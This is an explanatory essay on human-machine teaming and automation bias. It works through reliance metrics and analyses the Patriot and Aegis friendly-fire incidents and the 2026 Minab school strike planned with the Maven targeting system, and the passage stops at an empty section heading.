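# Human-machine teaming in high-stakes AI: the risks from misplaced trust, failed acceptance and attacks through people

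## What a human-machine team is and how its reliance is measured

A human-machine team consists of one or more people and an automated system whose tasks depend on each other's output. Examples are a radiologist and the software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, an air-defence crew and the computer that classifies radar tracks for it, and an engineer and the AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that change a live service under her supervision. Armies, hospitals and software companies set up these teams hoping that they will do better than the people or the system would alone. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) is a study of military teams by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States. It judges that a team will outperform its members only if the people can predict what the system will do, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions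 with its input and control it in time.

*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) lists ten related terms for this research. They range from human-machine interaction, in which a person operates a machine through an interface, to human-AI teaming systems, in which the machine has considerable autonomy. The boundaries between the terms are loose, so it is more useful to look at how the work fits together.

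### What separates a team from a person with a tool

The National Academies committee requires two things of a human-machine team: the person's work and the system's work must depend on each other, and the system must carry out its part with some independence. An infantry soldier's gun, helmet and map are therefore not members of the soldier's team, even though the soldier depends heavily on them. By the same test, several people who each report separately to an officer and receive separate orders are not a team either.

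*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) takes four degrees of dependence between team members from the psychology of human teams. In pooled work, each member contributes without dealing with the others, as when two readers grade the same scan separately and a fixed rule combines their grades. In sequential work, one member must act before the next can. In reciprocal work, members go back and forth two at a time, and in intensive work, all the members act as a unit.

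Timing matters more when tasks depend more on each other. The National Academies committee describes a study in which two people and a program controlled a remotely piloted aircraft as a team. The program could exchange messages with the people in restricted natural language, but it did not anticipate what they would need to know. They had to ask, which delayed the processing of targets. The people then adopted the program's way of working, and coordination broke down across the team. A test of the program's language ability alone would probably not have revealed this fault.

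A team also divides authority. One crew member flies the aircraft while another navigates, and the pilot may also make the final decisions. The committee treats final authority as separate from team membership, so a system can belong to the team and remain entirely under human command.

Much of what researchers study as teaming is simpler than this. Hughes and Habli reviewed 53 papers, 34 of which involved one person working with one AI system. In 18 studies the person's role was to accept or reject a recommendation and make the final decision, and games were the most common setting. Hughes and Habli question whether findings transfer between set-ups that differ so much. Their doubt is reasonable, because an experiment in which volunteers accept or reject picture labels is fairly relevant to a doctor using software as a second reader, but much less relevant to a crew that has seconds to decide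 whether to fire.

Some researchers think "teammate" is the wrong word. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers "supertools" or "active appliances", because the image of a perfect teammate may leave users "misled, deceived, and disappointed". According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the field, he also holds that calling AI systems teammates blurs responsibility, which calling them tools keeps with the person. The National Academies committee replied that soldiers have long worked with birds and other animals, so a team member need not be human, and that calling a system a teammate does not give it equal authority with anyone. It conceded that the systems of 2022 fell well short of being effective teammates. Still, both sides want people in charge, and the committee itself advises against giving AI systems human-like features. They still disagree about how the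 word "teammate" affects designers and users, which experiments could settle better than arguments over definitions.

### Approving an action and watching over it

People can hold authority over a machine in two ways. A person *in the loop* must approve each action before the system takes it. A person *on the loop* monitors a system that acts by itself, and she can step in to stop or change what it does. If the person does nothing because she is distracted or undecided, the system still acts when she is on the loop but not when she is in the loop.

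In the monitoring arrangement, which engineers call supervisory control, a person sets the goals, checks that operations are normal, and intervenes when they are not. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons allowed either arrangement, asking for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, interpreted this as requiring human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why a weapon is used, but not real-time control of it.

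Requiring a person to approve a system's actions is formally a stricter safeguard than having someone monitor it, but it doesn't guarantee meaningful control. A NATO working group, whose conclusions the National Academies committee reports, set five conditions for meaningful human control: freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to engage with it, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour and the effects of the environment. For example, an officer who must approve a target every twenty seconds and sees only the system's own summary can refuse, and her refusal counts, but she has neither the time nor the understanding to know when she should. A monitor with a good display and ten minutes to spare may have more control. Human oversight, in any useful sense, therefore means both an assigned duty and the practical ability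 to understand, question, override or stop a system.

### The risks: misplaced trust, failed acceptance and attack

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how reliable it is in the case at hand. The case matters because software that is right 95% of the time overall may be right much less often on an unusual patient or in bad weather. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes how calibration fails when people trust a system too much or too little.

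Too much trust leads to automation bias, in which a person favours the system's output over contrary evidence, or fails to act because the system raised no warning. Konaev and colleagues describe a flight-simulator experiment that tested 25 pilots for both errors. In one part, an automated alert reported an engine fire, although the other engine readings were normal and there were no other signs of trouble. Every pilot shut the engine down. In another part, the automation failed without any alert, for instance by loading a wrong altitude clearance. The pilots missed such failures 55% of the time, and the more experienced pilots were less likely to notice them. The experiment was small and used older cockpit automation, so its percentages are weak evidence of error rates with modern AI systems. But it shows that training and experience in a task do not guarantee that people will avoid automation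 bias.

Too little trust leads to under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring output that would have improved the decision. Konaev and colleagues attribute part of this to high expectations. People tend to expect a lot from intelligent systems, and when a system makes an error, especially an early one, they rate it lower than it deserves. Alert fatigue also leads to under-reliance. When many warnings are false or irrelevant, people respond less to all of them, including the true ones.

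Acceptance means that the intended users take up a system and keep using it as designed. If a hospital ward stops opening a warning program, it has not accepted the program, whereas a nurse who dismisses one correct warning is under-relying on it. Even an accurate system may not be accepted. The National Academies committee describes a deep-learning system that detected diabetic eye disease about as accurately as human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. The committee blames the failure on developers who had not taken the context of use into account.

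The remaining risk comes from attackers. A system's human attack surface is the set of ways an attacker can harm it by influencing the people who use, supervise or supply it. An attacker who cannot break into a weapon or a hospital network may still feed its operator a convincing false reading, or get a supplier to pass on a tampered component. Attackers may also try to undermine the operator's confidence in the system. The National Academies committee suggests that active suspicion is a different state of mind from low trust, and points out that people may mistrust a system because it performs poorly or because they suspect that someone has hacked it. If that is right, a rumour of a hack could lead people to stop using a system that works properly.

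### Why close coupling makes each risk worse

These risks exist wherever people use machines. They grow as the work of human and machine becomes more tightly coupled, meaning there is less time between one step and the next.

The most obvious reason is lack of time. A person who must answer before the next item arrives cannot compare the machine's output with anything else, as someone who reads a forecast in the morning can by noon. Stress makes this worse. Konaev and colleagues report that in emergencies, and when people do several things at once, they tend to follow machine recommendations even when other signs suggest that the recommendations are wrong. This haste also helps attackers, because whoever controls the output then controls the action that follows it. Time pressure reduces acceptance too, because users have a reason to work around a system that delays them at every step, whether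 or not it is right.

People also lose track of what is going on. *Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. Someone who has lost it because a machine was doing the work is *out of the loop*. If she has to take over, she must first find out what the system was doing and why it stopped. The National Academies committee concludes that this loss of awareness is least likely when AI helps people to understand events, for instance by drawing together large and varied sets of data. For AI that supports the decision itself, the committee calls for displays that let people easily see the basis of the advice. Over time, regular use of an automated aid can also cause *deskilling*, a lasting loss of a person's unaided ability. This removes the independent judgement she might have used to catch an error.

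People also get out of the habit of checking a system that is usually right. If a system is right 95% of the time, 19 checks in 20 find nothing wrong, and a busy person learns that checking is wasted effort. Several studies that Konaev and colleagues cite found that even skilled pilots and air traffic controllers detected malfunctions less well under automation than under manual control. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, add that people who feel safer often take more risks. Drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front, and drivers pay significantly less attention to the road when using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. Christianson and colleagues note that later work found the link between safety measures and risk-taking less clear-cut than its first proponent had claimed. Still, as a system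 improves and fails less often, the person meant to catch its failures becomes less ready for them.

### Trust in questionnaires and reliance in behaviour

Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable, and the National Academies committee adopts this definition. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Researchers have measured trust through questionnaires, brain activity and facial expressions. Some have recorded only whether people follow the system's advice and called the result trust, which causes confusion because the attitude and the behaviour do not always match. For example, a clerk may follow a program she distrusts because the rules require it, and a pilot may think highly of an autopilot and still check it.

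Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, looked for evidence on what happens after an error. In a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues that deliberately exposed people to AI mistakes, people reported trusting the system less but followed it nearly as much as before. In another study, high stakes lowered stated trust more than they lowered actual reliance. The evidence is thin, because the review covered only six studies and only one of them introduced explicit errors. Even so, it is enough to conclude that a trust survey is a poor substitute for a record of what people did.

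Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reach the same view from 22 studies that measured behaviour. High trust in a system may mean only that the person and the system tend to agree, including when both are wrong. The National Academies committee cites work showing that even correctly calibrated trust makes no difference to the result if the person and the machine perform well and badly on the same cases, because the person has no better answer to substitute. It can even make sense to rely on a system that does a task worse than a person would, if that frees the person for something more important.

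### The two rates

The simplest measure of reliance is how often a person's final answer agrees with the AI's. This is a poor measure because it includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer anyway. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common refinements. The *switch fraction* is how often people drop their first answer and adopt the AI's, and the *weight of advice* is how far they move towards the AI's answer on a continuous scale. Neither shows whether people were right to change their answers. To find that out, an evaluator has to measure separately how often people accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice.

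A hypothetical example shows why both are necessary. Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 950 right. The person who makes the final decision accepts 98% of the right advice and rejects 30% of the wrong advice. Because the questions are yes-or-no, rejecting a wrong answer always yields the right one.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 931 (team right) | 19 (team wrong) | 950 |
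| AI is wrong | 35 (team wrong) | 15 (team right) | 50 |

The team gets 931 + 15 = 946 cases right, four fewer than the AI alone, even though the person seems careful. She rejects only 2% of the good advice and catches 30% of the bad. But there is nineteen times as much good advice as bad, so of the 34 times she overrules the system, she is wrong 19 times and right only 15.

Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *a* the rate at which the person accepts right advice, and *r* the rate at which the person rejects wrong advice. The team's accuracy is then *pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*, and the team beats the AI only if (1 − *p*)*r* is greater than *p*(1 − *a*). With *p* at 95% and *a* at 98%, the person would have to reject more than 38% of the wrong advice for the team to beat the AI. If *r* were 30%, the person would have to accept more than 98.4% of the right advice. The condition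 is harder to meet when the AI is more accurate and easier when it makes more errors, which an attacker may be able to cause.

Counting right answers treats all errors as equally serious, which they seldom are in high-stakes work. The person in the example corrects 15 of the machine's errors and adds 19 of her own. If the machine's errors do at least 27% more harm on average than hers, the team is better than the machine alone despite its lower score. This could happen if the machine's errors send healthy people to surgery while hers only lead to a repeat test.

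These rates still mix two kinds of acceptance, since a person may accept right advice because it changed her mind or because she already agreed. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two narrower measures for such experiments. *Relative AI reliance* is the rate at which a person switches to the AI's answer when her first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the rate at which she keeps her first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong.

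The narrower measures can give quite different results for the same person. Suppose that the person in the example, working alone, would have been right in 855 of the 950 cases where the AI is right and in 20 of the 50 where it is wrong, or 875 in all. Suppose also that she never changes an answer on which she and the AI agree. To reach 931, she must have switched to the AI's answer in 76 of the 95 cases where it could have corrected her, a relative AI reliance of 80%. To reach 15, she must have kept her own answer in 15 of the 20 cases where she was right and the AI was wrong, a relative self-reliance of 75%. The 98% therefore overstates how open she is to correction. The 30% understates how well she keeps to a correct answer, because in 30 of the 50 cases where the AI was wrong she had made the same mistake. The AI raises her total from 875 to 946, still short of the 950 it gets right alone.

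Published values of such rates need some caution because 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers as participants, and about a third used a simulated AI. Outside the laboratory, it is also hard to measure how a person treats wrong advice, because a good system rarely gives it. In the example, the person receives right advice 950 times and wrong advice only 50 times. By the usual formula for sampling error, an observed rejection rate of 30% in 50 cases is compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 43%. The break-even point of 38% lies inside that range, so a thousand decisions would not be enough to tell whether she helps or harms. If the system were right 999 times in 1,000, there would be only one case of wrong advice to judge by.

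## Patriot and Aegis: two air-defence systems with opposite habits of trust

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, and Aegis does similar work aboard US Navy ships. In both, a radar tracks objects in the air, software helps to classify them as friendly, unknown or hostile, and guided missiles destroy the threats. Operators can set either system to fire by itself unless someone stops it. The software in these incidents followed rules that engineers had written, whereas the AI that helped to select targets in 2026 had learned from data. The crews still had a similar task, which was to decide quickly whether to act on a machine's classification of something they could not see.

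The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two of them, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In the other, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

### A Tornado that looked like a missile

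The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was in Kuwait, protecting ground troops from Iraqi ballistic missiles. It could also fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) sets out what happened. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, the Tornado was returning from Iraq and had just begun its descent towards its base. Patriot's computer checked the aircraft's flight path against the system's criteria for anti-radiation missiles. These criteria covered the many types in use worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq, and were broad enough for the descending Tornado to meet them. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

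The battery then queried the track through *identification friend or foe* (IFF), a radio signal that equipment on an aircraft answers automatically, but got no reply. The battery's encrypted channel, Mode 4, was working, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault. The RAF inquiry thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and some power failures triggered no cockpit warning, so the airmen did not know about the fault. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The inquiry counted this as a contributing factor, although the codes would not have helped if a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set.

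The crew had about one minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of air traffic. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both airmen.

The symbol on the screen and the missing IFF reply both seemed to support the decision, but they were not independent evidence, because the computer already used a missing reply as one of its signs of a hostile missile. The inquiry also found that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

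### An F/A-18 and a missile that did not exist

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted someone to take a second look before the system fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, describes how the commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

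On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier. In his last e-mail home, he had named avoiding Patriot missiles among his main concerns (UPI, 2003). The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives US Central Command's account of his death. One battery reported his jet as an Iraqi missile, and a command centre designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front line, also detected a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the jet was a missile.

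Agreement between two radars is good evidence only if the same fault is unlikely to mislead both. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The political scientist Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that when Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" of ballistic missiles. The second report may therefore have had the same cause as the first. False tracks were a known problem at the time. In a press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, an embedded journalist recalls a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, running into a command post and shouting "Don't shoot!"

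Accounts of the final step differ. According to The Washington Post, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley writes that the tactical director there told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile with its own seeker and found White's aircraft. Both versions may describe the same order, since in that mode an order to ready the launchers was in effect an order to fire. If Hawley is right, the second look failed because the director did not know, or forgot under pressure, what the order would do.

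An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks the board was judging with hindsight, and Central Command decided no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Four thousand friendly flights for each enemy missile

In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The Defense Science Board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights per enemy missile. With so few real targets, even a very low error rate can make a large share of the alarms false. The figures below assume that the system detects all nine missiles and misclassifies a fixed share of friendly flights.

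| Friendly flights misclassified | Expected false alarms | Share of all alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 4% |

Even if a system classified 99.9% of flights correctly, a crew that fired at every alarm would be firing at its own side four times out of five. Patriot needed to be more accurate still, because several of its 60 or so units could observe the same flight. The Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft.

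Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. But it engaged only eleven targets, so 18% of its engagements were against friendly aircraft. When an alarm sounds, the 18% figure is a much better guide to how much the crew should trust it, though eleven engagements are too few for a precise estimate.

The automation also had successes against missiles. All nine threatened areas that Patriot was defending, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so. It concluded that a largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for skies full of friendly aircraft. It also blamed weak links between air-defence systems, which could leave a battery "very much alone", and the poor performance of Mode 4. Training exercises had already exposed the Mode 4 problem, and the board was puzzled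 that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

### How the Army and the Navy organised their crews

The Army later came to prefer automatic firing, but when it first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Hawley recounts that this mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where the computer could run the battle with little risk to friendly aircraft. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, among many more ambiguous objects.

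Short-range ballistic missiles changed this, because they arrive too fast for a person to control each step of an engagement. Patriot crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army became confident in it. The Army then reduced the training and experience of its crews. Hawley warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that this would lead to trouble. After the shootdowns, a technical specialist from the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

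*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET paper by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), compares the Army's approach to Patriot with the Navy's approach to Aegis. The two systems offer nearly the same options. Operators can identify tracks themselves, let the computer identify them but fire by hand, or let the system fire unless someone intervenes. The services differ in how they have told their people to use these options.

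| | Patriot, US Army, around 2003 | Aegis, US Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of working | Automatic engagement, the default in 2002 guidance | Decisions by people, with automation available |
| Training | Rote drills, and trust in the system | Warnings that equipment fails, and stress on the sailor's responsibility |
| Crew | Often inexperienced, with little time in the role | Several qualified officers and sailors help to identify a track |
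| Authority to fire | A battery could fire in self-defence without outside approval | The ship's commander |

Kahn and colleagues argue from this comparison that organisations can build automation bias into their doctrine. A soldier who follows the default mode, the drills and the lessons of the last war is doing what the Army taught, so the bias need not be one careless person's lapse. On this view, requiring a person's approval is not enough, because a crew may have learned to approve whatever the system proposes. In the Tornado incident, the Patriot crew themselves decided to fire. Hawley likewise says that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

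The RAF inquiry supports this argument, since it reached its view of Patriot training separately, from the evidence of one shootdown. The contrast with the Navy is less secure, because ships and batteries differ in crew, mission and surroundings as well as doctrine. Under the Aegis training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote, crews were also to suspect a faulty IFF and have aircraft investigate a silent contact, but if time was short they were to assume it was an enemy. A Tornado with a dead IFF and one minute to spare might have fared no better under that rule.

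### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and its crew had intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark. The Vincennes crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and decided to fire about four minutes after it appeared on radar.

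Aegis data correctly showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner does after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of harm from bias against the automation. They conclude that people taught by their organisation to be sceptical of a system can still misread it, especially under extreme stress.

It is doubtful that distrust was the cause. Ding reports several explanations for the false altitude reports:

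- Official investigators thought that the crew expected an attack and unconsciously misread whatever did not fit. They called this "scenario fulfilment".
- The display did not show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling. Operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, while fighting a battle. They may also have mistaken the airliner's shrinking distance for a shrinking altitude.
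- Aegis may have changed the airliner's track number automatically, from 4474 to a number that another ship had entered. By the time the crew asked about 4474, the computer had given that number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier.

Only the official explanation resembles under-reliance, and even in that account the crew did not knowingly reject the computer's data. If the track number changed, they relied on Aegis and received correct information about the wrong aircraft. The Vincennes case therefore shows that leaving decisions to people doesn't prevent disasters, but we can learn little from it about what happens when an organisation teaches too much scepticism. The manual that Kahn and colleagues quote is also weak evidence of what the crew had learned, because it dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown.

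### Ding's case against software acquisition

Ding looks for the causes much earlier, in how the armed forces buy software. In the usual "waterfall" process, officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators try it near the end, when changes are expensive. He expects this to cause accidents in three ways: contractors build confusing displays, nobody discovers how crews will really use the system, and known hazards remain because it is too late to redesign.

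Aegis provides strong evidence about displays. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier systems, argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. According to Jaffe, the Navy reviewed the written software requirements and then held a single meeting about them, which lasted a few hours. Government auditors also criticised the sea tests because crews could work out roughly when and from where a mock attack would come. Their report came out three weeks after the Vincennes disaster, but they had finished their interviews months before the disaster, so hindsight cannot explain the criticism.

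In 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot system at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 soldiers. The crew had kept the system running so long that a timing error had built up in its software. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they wrongly assumed that no one would run the system that long without restarting it. Operational testing before 2003 also revealed that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the problem nor included it in operators' training.

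Ding concedes that two rival theories explain part of what happened. The ghost tracks fit "normal accidents" theory, which holds that complex systems with little slack will sometimes fail through interactions nobody foresaw. The Patriot crews' inexperience fits the theory of "high-reliability organisations", which attributes safety to skilled staff who learn from errors and can depart from procedure. But he doubts that more experienced operators would have greatly reduced the risk, because they would still have had little time or information with which to overrule Patriot.

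The Tornado inquiry counts partly against him here. A crew in the habit of waiting would probably have seen the track reclassified. But waiting is dangerous when the missile is real and aimed at the crew, so the choice depended on whether they could have recognised a friendly aircraft within that minute. The inquiry thought a better view of the surrounding air traffic would probably have let them do so. They lacked it because equipment had not arrived, which has little to do with doctrine or software design.

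The two explanations are compatible, and Hawley, on whom both sides rely, accepts parts of each. He blames the Army for teaching unquestioning trust and the acquisition process for leaving proper evaluation until too late. Patriot's history supports Kahn and colleagues on one point, because the Army moved from forbidding automatic operation to making it the default. Ding better explains why even a careful crew might misread a display. Neither argument can show how much each cause contributed, because both rest on a few disasters and lack counts of how often crews handled similar tracks correctly.

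Ding describes one case where a different process went well. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the US Air Force planned flights with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit, which builds programs in short cycles with regular user feedback. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the team fixed it within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission. It was also a planning task, so it is little evidence that the same method would prevent mistaken shootdowns.

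### What changed, and what happened next

The first countermeasure, putting the launchers on standby, failed within two weeks. After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its controllers. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for such approval. Patriot did not fire again in that war, but Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles, so nobody learned how much the restriction would have weakened the defence against them. Similar limits were still in force in 2017.

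The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over major actions, repairing Mode 4 and improving the links between air-defence systems. The RAF inquiry asked for more research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and for closer coordination over the use of airspace. The commander who reviewed the inquiry also asked for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. By May 2004 the Ministry of Defence had reported that work on the recommendations was under way.

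The Army added more oversight to Patriot's firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley found that the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In operational tests of new Patriot software, crews still had similar incidents, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley gives no rates, so the changes may have made such errors rarer without eliminating them.

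An Aegis crew made another such error in December 2024, though nobody died. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from a nearby American carrier and narrowly missed a second jet, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking the ships with drones and cruise missiles. The cruiser's crew mistook the jet for one of those missiles, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

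This time the display lacked the right answer. The ship's screens showed the jets as "unknown", according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), which also reports that the Navy later spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The people involved could still have avoided the error, and investigators called the commander's decision "neither reasonable nor justified", as the news site Militarnyi reported. The Navy has several people identify a track, but this protects a ship only if one of them is willing to object. The Navy itself blamed too little joint training with the rest of the carrier group, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup", its term for crew members speaking up when they see a colleague about to make a mistake.

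## The Minab school strike and the Maven targeting system

The Patriot and Aegis crews had minutes or less to judge a moving object, whereas the school that American missiles hit in Minab, in southern Iran, had stood in the same place for years. The strike came on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran, when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. US forces planned the campaign with the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence and recommends targets. People still reviewed and approved the targets, but none of them caught the out-of-date record of the school.

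### What Maven does

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage with computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. Google was its first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests, and Palantir took over (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*).

Maven now does much more. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that the system merges radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). When an officer clicks on a target in that picture, Maven identifies the unit best placed to strike it and proposes a direction of attack and a weapon. Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems.

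Since late 2024 Maven has also included Claude, a large language model from Anthropic. According to Klare, commanders can use Maven and Claude together to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system can read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Military Times reports that Claude ranks targets and drafts a legal justification for each strike, but *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. The government has since barred Anthropic from military work, after the company refused to let the military use its model for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

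In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status that should secure its long-term funding. The armed forces already depended on it. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that the US carried out 13,500 strikes in Iran and that Maven supported almost all of them.

Maven's published accuracy figures predate this war. According to Military Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024 showed Maven identifying objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These percentages don't distinguish objects the software missed from objects it mislabelled, and the software has probably changed since. They also don't help much in judging the Minab strike, where people needed to know whether an old record about a fixed building was still true.

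A system's confidence rating may not help its users much either. Military Times describes an experimental Air Force targeting program that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence. The general who described it in 2021 attributed the problem to the wrong training data.

### Where people decide

Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) reports him as saying that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when, which puts them in the loop, in the sense used earlier.

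Former military leaders described to Albergotti the process for a "deliberate target", a site that planners select in advance. Analysts add the site to a list that the United States has built up over decades, which CENTCOM maintains and military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers look at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they would normally ask for a computer-vision check, which compares satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes. A commander then decides whether to strike.

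An additional, optional step, target vetting, checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a former senior intelligence official who considered it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether CENTCOM vetted the target before the Minab strike.

The computer comparison begins only when a reviewer already suspects a change, so a reviewer who waits for the computer to flag one will never request the comparison. This weakness has little to do with the quality of the software.

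### What the public record shows

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, on land that had once been part of the base. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, found that a wall separating the school from the base had appeared between 2013 and 2016. Commercial images show that the separating walls and entrances were complete by 2017, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation in detail. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. The school also had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings.

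The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame, then said in July that perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what happened. However, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report of 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Hindustan Times reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The mission concluded that the United States had failed to meet the laws-of-war requirement to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

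Death tolls differ, and the highest is from Cohen's CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

| People killed | Who gave the count | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 168 children and 14 adults | Iranian state media | Cohen |
| At least 175 | Iranian authorities | Human Rights Watch |
| At least 168, more than 100 of them under 12 | UN and Iranian officials | Military Times |
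| More than 150 | UN fact-finding mission | Hindustan Times |
| More than 150, including at least 123 children | Bloomberg | NDTV |

The figure 168 appears in one row as the number of children killed and in another as the minimum total death toll, so someone may have confused the two. Human Rights Watch reviewed lists with dozens of names and immediately matched some to body bags and coffins, but it was checking individual deaths, not counting all the dead. According to Bloomberg, even the lowest figures make Minab the deadliest American targeting error for children this century.

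### How the target passed review, according to officials

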